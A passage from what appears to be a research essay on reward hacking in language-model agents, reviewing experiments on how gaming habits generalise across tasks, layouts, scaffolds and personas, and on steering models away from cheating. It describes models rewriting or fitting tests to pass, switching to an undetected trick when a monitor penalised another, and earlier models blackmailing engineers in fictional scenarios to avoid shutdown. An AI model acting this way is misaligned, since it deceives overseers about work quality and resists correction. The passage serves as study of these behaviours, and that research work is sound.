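One of their experiments trained a model on examples closer to gaming. The bad examples were replies that gamed the stated criterion of some small task, always under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own replies to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Under the grading-script instruction, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. This rose to 6.7% after training on the bad examples alone, and to 15.7% after training on a mixture that was four-fifths clean. Under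 the ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. Each figure for a trained model comes from the point in training where the rate under the grading-script instruction was highest, so the 15.7% somewhat overstates the effect. The experiment also did not check whether the model gamed new tasks.

If reinforcement learning works similarly, the sceptic's advice to repair the setting carries a risk. A developer who closes a leak in most training tasks but misses a few creates this kind of contrast if some feature distinguishes the tasks that still reward gaming from similar ones that don't. The agent might then learn to game only when that feature is present, and pass every test that lacks it. Nobody has yet shown this for gaming, and the risk is no reason to leave the other leaks open, but it suggests that the tasks a repair missed are worth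 testing separately.

### Gaming that carries over to new tasks

The Countdown-Code experiments provide some of the best evidence on how far a learned gaming habit spreads. Khalifa and colleagues tested models on the arithmetic puzzles used in training and on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. The models could see up to three of the tests for each programming problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model then judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had gamed them, for instance by returning memorised answers.

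On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gamed 4% of these solutions before any training on the puzzles and 41% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after imitating worked examples, but reinforcement learning raised its rate to 17%. Rates on the harder LeetCode problems were lower, between 10% and 14%.

The models also used a different technique on HumanEval. The worked examples had taught them to rewrite the program that checks the answer, but here they mostly wrote solutions that fitted only the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the measure and not just one technique. If that is right, the habit is wider than the shortcut the sceptic describes.

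However, the new problems had the same format as the puzzles. In both, the model received one file for the solution and one for the tests, had to return both, and was told that its reward depended on passing. This format could have been the trigger.

An experiment by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, suggests that the layout matters a great deal. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzles, using a method designed to confine gaming to a removable part of the model. With that part still in place, the model gamed 39.6% of LeetCode runs in the familiar layout, up from 11.5% before reinforcement learning. They then tried five layouts less like the training one. In one of them, the model could see the tests but not edit them, and it gamed 40.6% of runs, up from 12.3%. In the other four, the rate was within about two percentage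 points of its level before reinforcement learning.

So the habit carried over to new problems and new means, but mostly not to new layouts. This finding calls for caution because the eight models that Ward and colleagues trained varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points on LeetCode in the familiar layout. A new layout can also remove both the cue and the opportunity to game, in which case a low rate is weak evidence about the trigger. Still, the result counts against reading the Countdown-Code figures as proof of a general tendency to cheat.

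### Rewarding gaming on only some prompts

Ward and colleagues also built six toy settings in which gaming earned extra reward on only half of the prompts. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to answer simple questions, add numbers or sort lists. In one setting, the model earned extra reward for putting words like "actually" into answers about an object's colour, but not into answers about its size or category. In another, the same trick earned extra reward only when the question was about a city in the Americas. The reward itself therefore favours an agent like Agent B.

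Such a reward doesn't always produce a gated habit. In the sorting task, a model could earn a reward on some prompts by copying out the list unsorted. In the usual version, the prompts where copying earned no reward also specified an output format, which made them easy to recognise. When the researchers removed the format instruction, the only remaining clue was that those lists began with their largest number. The model didn't pick up on this clue. It copied every list, even when copying earned no reward, and never learned to sort.

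A trigger can therefore also include tasks that didn't reward the habit. Its width depends partly on which differences the model can detect during training, and a larger model might well have detected the clue.

The researchers made a similar change to the arithmetic puzzles for Qwen3-8B. Half of the prompts told the model that changes to the test file would have no effect, and gaming earned no reward on those prompts. According to Ward and colleagues, a model could keep learning to solve these puzzles honestly even while it learned to game the others every time. When gaming earned reward on every puzzle, models without safeguards ended up much worse at honest solving. With the half-and-half mixture, they solved about as many puzzles as the models with safeguards. This is probably the closest anyone has come to training Agent B, although the experiment was meant to compare safeguards, not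 to measure how wide the trigger is.

Khalifa and colleagues may have found another gated habit. They trained models with a sentence that described a loophole in the checking program and how to use it. The models gamed nearly 100% of puzzles when the sentence was present and almost none when it was absent. But they might have gamed the puzzles because the sentence practically invites it. To find out how much of the difference came from training, a tester would have to give the same sentence to a model that had never trained on the puzzles.

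Penalties can also change how a model games its task. Ward and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it replacing the checking program with one that always passes, the only trick the monitor could detect. The model gave up that trick entirely and instead removed a rule from the checker in about 26% of runs. This looks like a broad disposition to game the check, expressed by a different method. It could equally be a second narrow habit, since training kept rewarding the new trick while the monitor missed it.

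### Good conduct behind a gate

Training can also confine good behaviour to narrow contexts. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, their standard safety training used chat data that did not cover agents with tools. A model could therefore learn to behave well in conversation without learning to do so as an agent.

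Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to fix this. Training on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

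For some kinds of training, these results support the sceptic's view that a model which behaves well only on cases like its training has a local habit rather than a virtue. But they also show that developers can influence how widely a behaviour generalises, which would be surprising if models could have only narrow habits.

### Measuring the width of a trigger

The width of a trigger is a matter of degree, and a tester could measure it by graphing how gaming changes across contexts. The tester would rank new contexts by similarity to the training context, measure the gaming rate in each, and subtract the rate of the same model before it learned the habit. If the excess drops to zero with any change in context, the trigger is close to a single string. If the excess declines slowly as the contexts become less similar, the trigger is wide. If it doesn't decline, the tester has found no gate.

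Published figures already supply a few points for such graphs. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the grading-script instruction, the exact instruction raised misaligned answers by 11.4 percentage points over the original model. A similar instruction that didn't describe gaming raised them by 4.5 points, less than half as much. For the LeetCode problems in Ward and colleagues' experiment, the excess was 28.1 points in the familiar layout, 28.3 when the model could not edit the tests, and at most about 2 in the other four contexts. The excess seems to stay level and then drop sharply, but there are too few contexts to tell where the drop occurs or what feature marks it.

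A proper test would have to keep the opportunity to game and the difficulty of the honest work roughly constant, since either alone can change the gaming rate.

Similarity is harder to define. The Hitler persona came back under an instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning, while Haiku's denials stopped when one word of a question was changed without altering its meaning. A tester could rank the contexts by similarity of wording and again by similarity of meaning, then check which ranking the gaming rate follows more smoothly, which would also help identify the trigger. As with any proposed trigger, the tester has to fix both rankings before the runs begin.

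Each trained model needs its own curve. If half the models in a group game 90% of runs in some context and the other half game none, the average of 45% describes none of them. Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. If five models' habits each stopped abruptly, but at different distances from the training context, their average would appear to decline gradually.

Running each of five models 100 times in each of ten contexts would take 5,000 runs, plus at least 1,000 for the original model. If a model gamed none of its 100 runs in a context, its true rate of gaming there could still be up to about 3%.

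Weighting each context on such a curve by how often it occurs gives Epstein's average. Mischel and Shoda would treat the curve as part of the agent's signature and want to know why it falls where it does. If the curve drops sharply just outside the training context, a sceptic could argue that the agent learned a shortcut. That would be harder to argue if the curve stayed level across new tasks, new layouts and new ways of cheating.

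Few people could currently draw the curve for a leading model, because ranking contexts by their similarity to training requires knowing what the training contained, and most developers keep that private. Outsiders can use a search program like SURF to find some of the contexts where a habit appears, but they cannot tell how similar those contexts are to the ones where the model learned it.

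## Does the pattern belong to the model or to what surrounds it?

When Mischel and Shoda recorded children's tempers at a summer camp, they could assume that each pattern belonged to the child, because a child brings the same brain and the same past to every situation. A developer can change the parts of an AI agent separately, by putting the same model into another scaffold, putting another model into the same scaffold, or telling the model to play a different character. A gaming habit may survive some of these changes and not others.

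### One record, three verdicts

The pattern could belong to at least three things. One is the trained weights, which stay the same in every conversation. Another is the persona, the character the model adopts in a conversation, such as its default helpful assistant. The third is the scaffolded agent, the whole system of model, tools, memory and instructions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, draws similar distinctions in discussing what in a language model could have a mind.

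Agent B games the scoring in every run where it can read the scoring script, and in no others. If the habit belongs to the model and its scaffold together, this record describes that agent directly, and the agent has a stable if-then signature. The same model in a new scaffold would then be a different agent, with no record yet.

If the habit belongs to the weights, then the scaffold and the persona are part of the situation. Agent B's record covers only one scaffold and one persona. It shows that these weights game scripts they can read in that combination, but not whether they do so in any other.

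Attributing the pattern to the persona leads to the strangest result. Suppose a readable script makes the model switch from a careful assistant to a character that wants to win at any cost. Then that character gamed all of its runs and the careful assistant gamed none. Neither has an if-then pattern, and Epstein's averages, 100% and 0%, describe them perfectly.

Concluding that the model switched characters requires evidence besides the gaming itself. Otherwise, anyone could explain any change in behaviour by inventing a new character. A change in unrelated behaviour would be such evidence. For example, models trained on poisoned fish recipes gave bad advice about money after a mention of the sea, which looked more like a change of character than a single learned response.

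*Where is the Mind?* also describes an objection to treating the model, or one conversation with it, as a single subject. Models behave differently in different conversations, and a user can sometimes "jailbreak" a model so that its character seems to change partway through. Mischel and Shoda would reply that variation counts against a single subject only if it is erratic. If the same circumstances bring out the same behaviour each time, the variation may be part of what the subject is like.

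Some habits depend on more than the model's weights. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that a language model retains nothing from earlier exchanges, so any memory of them has to come from outside the model. The models that found a solution file and kept reusing it in later games could do so only because the earlier games were still in their context.

### Moving a model to another scaffold

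Agent B's record comes from one pairing of a model with a scaffold. Suppose a tester tries the other pairings on tasks with a readable script. The gaming rates could come out in several ways, including these:

| If the habit belongs to | Model 1, scaffold 1 (Agent B) | Model 1, scaffold 2 | Model 2, scaffold 1 | Model 2, scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The scaffold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
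| The pairing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows agree about Agent B, so its own record can't decide between them.

In their data tasks, Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one, OpenCode. GPT-5.4's gaming rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Sonnet's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. When each combination of task, data size and prompt is weighted equally, GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4.7 percentage points and Sonnet's fell by 4.2, and chance could explain both changes. Sonnet still gamed more than GPT-5.4, which suggests that the overall rate depends mostly on the model. But the results are also consistent with a 13-point increase for GPT-5.4. The figures are averages over three kinds of task, so they don't show whether each model's pattern across tasks changed.

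*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three scaffolds and two models on 50 tasks. The scaffolds' success rates differed by at most 8 points, but these averages hid a pattern in the failures. Each scaffold had its own mix of failures, which was similar with either model, so the pattern followed the scaffold.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold could still matter, because the remaining 65% includes interactions as well as noise, and an if-then pattern is an interaction.

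*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a pattern that may belong to the pairing of model and scaffold. It tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five scaffolds. Of the four, qwen3.8-flash-next complied most often in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6% of cases) but least often when it could reach the rules only by searching for them (82.1%). Another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, behaved much the same in every scaffold. The evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the study, like the two coding comparisons, didn't measure gaming.

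### Measuring people, played characters and models

Other researchers have applied the psychologists' questions to language models. None of the three studies below measured gaming. They differ in whether they measured people, characters that a model played, or the model itself.

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire that scores five personality traits, each out of 60. They then told each model that it was in a place such as a bar, or had been through an event such as losing a job, and gave it the questionnaire again. They tested four models with their default character, plus two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which both ran on one of those models, GPT-4o-mini.

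When GPT-4o-mini was run on its own and told it was somewhere new, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. The drop was generally 4 to 6 points inside CAMEL and nearly 20 in several places inside AutoGen. The weights were the same in all three cases, so the size of the drop depended on the scaffold. Yu and colleagues didn't test a second model in either framework, so the effect could come from the scaffold alone or from its pairing with GPT-4o-mini.

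The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini to play characters with high, medium or low levels of each trait. Its extraversion score was 52.5 when they asked for a high level and 20.9 when they asked for a low one, a much larger difference than any place or event produced. A model's personality score therefore partly reflects the character it has been told to play. The questionnaire also records only how a model describes itself, and an agent that describes itself as conscientious may still copy the answers from a grader's folder.

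In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) first took three posts from different communities by each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o score the posts on 26 traits, values and attitudes. About 74% of the variance in scores was within persons and 26% between them. On the face of it, this strongly supports Mischel's side of the old dispute.

But chance alone could produce a between-person share close to the 26% the researchers found. If a user's three posts had nothing in common, the users' averages would still differ by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. Comparing that third with the variance within persons gives a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The researchers acknowledge that 26% is probably an upper bound. The other 74% also includes scoring errors, which may be large, because the researchers scored each post by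 two methods and the two scores for the same trait correlated only 0.06 on average. Some of the variation is real, because posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, as one would expect. But without repeated posts from the same community, nobody can tell how much of the rest would recur.

Harry and colleagues then gave three models 127 questions, either alone or with one of six descriptions of the user's state of mind. Adding a description changed the models' answers, but which description it was made little difference. This shows how models react to a user's state, but not whether a model's own conduct varies with its situation. Many of the questions also came from opinion surveys, and there may be little reason to answer those differently for an anxious user.

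Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, returned to the same Reddit data with a model of behaviour close to the variance model for gaming:

behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

Correcting for the small number of posts reduced the between-person share of variance for five personality traits to about 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 then played the users from written profiles. Differences between the played characters made up 91% of the variance, or 80% when the prompt also named the community. The characters were more like Agent A, with its one rate everywhere, than like anyone with a strong if-then signature. Part of the gap must come from noise, because the scoring of the real posts was much less precise than the model's direct ratings.

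Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed profile cannot reproduce how a particular person reacts to a particular situation if the profile contains no information about that reaction beyond the person's general type. The proof concerns copying a real person. It allows a played character's behaviour to depend on the situation in any way, so a persona could still have its own signature. In another version, the community helped select an identity for the model to play from a set based on groups of users with similar trait scores, and the between-person share fell to 29%.

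### Changing the inside of a model

Mischel and Shoda could only infer the network of beliefs and goals that they thought lay behind a child's signature, because they couldn't alter one part of a child's mind and then repeat the same situation. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change these during a run, which they call steering, and see what the model does in the same situation.

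Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used this method on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each of five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They then searched the model's activations for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. For example, a feature for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. The result hardly changed when they reworded the reactions, so the feature did not depend only on particular words.

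Finally, they added or subtracted each feature while the model gave advice about new situations. The table shows how often the model chose the option typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No change | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The features for extraversion and neuroticism clearly affect the model's choices in situations that weren't used to find them, but the openness feature barely does. These effects are averaged over many situations, so they support a broad tendency of the kind Epstein described but can't show whether a feature acts more strongly in some situations than in others.

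In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in two other small models. They told each model to play characters with opposite traits and recorded which neurons, the model's individual computing units, were active more often for one character than for the other. The neurons involved depended on the topic. For a single trait, they could differ as much between two topics as between two traits, while questions on the same topic produced similar activity.

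This resembles Mischel and Shoda's idea that each situation activates its own part of a stable network. But questions on one topic also share vocabulary, which could make the activity similar even if personality played no part. The researchers also displayed the groups with a method chosen to separate them as much as possible. Steering with neurons matched to the topic worked only slightly better than an earlier neuron method, scoring 9.26 out of 10 against 9.09 on the researchers' own test. The neurons were identified by having the models play assigned characters, so they may have little to do with how a model behaves by default.

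### Steering an agent away from gaming

The most direct evidence about gaming comes from Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. From 24 runs, they collected passages in which the model moved towards cheating and passages in which it explicitly declined to. They took the difference between the average activations in the two sets as a single direction along which they could shift the model's activations.

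They then ran 30 other tasks twice each. Without steering, the model gamed 27% of runs. Pushing its activations away from cheating reduced this to between 0% and 3%, and the model solved the original, fair versions of the tasks about as often as before. Steering in the same direction also reduced gaming from 42% to 28% on 309 written tasks that involved no agentic coding.

The direction removed most or all of the gaming in the coding tasks but only a third of it in the written ones, which suggests that the two kinds of gaming share part of a cause. If they had nothing in common inside the model, a direction found in one should not have affected the other, and if they had exactly the same cause, we would expect it to work about equally well on both. This fits only loosely with what *Where is the Mind?* calls gateway features, single directions that shape a model's behaviour in most contexts.

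This evidence has several limitations. The written tasks needed a push of 24 units, compared with 2 to 8 in the coding tasks, and a push of 24 may change more than the model's tendency to game. The passages in which the model declined to cheat usually came just before it handed in its work, so the direction also moves the model towards finishing. Some of the drop in gaming could therefore come from agents that gave up sooner. The experiments also used only one model, and seeing no gaming in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

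Even a clean result would not show that the direction normally produces gaming, just as a sedative can stop an angry man from shouting even though a lack of sedatives didn't make him angry. The direction might also represent the idea of cheating without making the model cheat. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) finds directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated by comparing pairs of ordinary sentences. Each direction correctly sorted all 20 pairs held back for checking. That shows the models can distinguish these ideas, which a thoroughly honest model would also need to do.

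Meek and colleagues' experiment also shows why it matters in practice whether a pattern is attributed to the model or to what surrounds it. Adding rules against gaming to the model's standing instructions reduced gaming to 2% without any steering. A sentence in the task telling the model to disregard such rules then undid most of the improvement. As with the restrained agent, the rules removed the habit only if they count as part of the agent; otherwise they masked it.

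### Two experiments that would decide it

A tester could settle much of this by testing every combination of several models, scaffolds and personas in the same situations. Every scaffold would have to preserve the opportunities for gaming.

The tester would first repeat each combination unchanged to see how closely its two patterns of gaming rates match. Suppose they correlate at 0.8. If the correlation is still about 0.8 when the same model moves to a new scaffold, the pattern belongs to the model. If it drops to zero, but different models in the same scaffold have similar patterns, the pattern belongs to the scaffold. If only unchanged combinations match, it belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold. The same comparison works for personas. Mischel and Shoda subtracted the group's average in each situation, but a tester who did this separately within each scaffold would erase any pattern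 that the scaffold gives to all its models.

Four models, three scaffolds, three personas and four situations make 144 cells. If the variation resembles that in the games, each cell would need 72 runs for a stability of about 0.8. The experiment would then take 10,368 runs and cost between about $52,000 and $518,000, at $5 to $50 a run.

The other experiment would look for a common cause in an agent with several triggers, for example one that games when it can read the scoring script, when it finds a solution file and when it notices a bug. The tester would find a direction using only the runs with a readable script, fix the strength of the push, and apply both unchanged to the other two situations. As a control, the tester would apply a random direction at the same strength. The tester would also check that the agent still attempts and solves honest tasks.

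If gaming disappeared in all three situations, the three triggers would probably lead to one disposition. If it disappeared only where the tester had found the direction, the agent would more likely have three separate habits, much as the sceptic about traits expects. As a further check, the tester could add the direction instead of removing it. If the direction produces gaming, adding it should make the agent game in situations where it had the opportunity but had always worked honestly.
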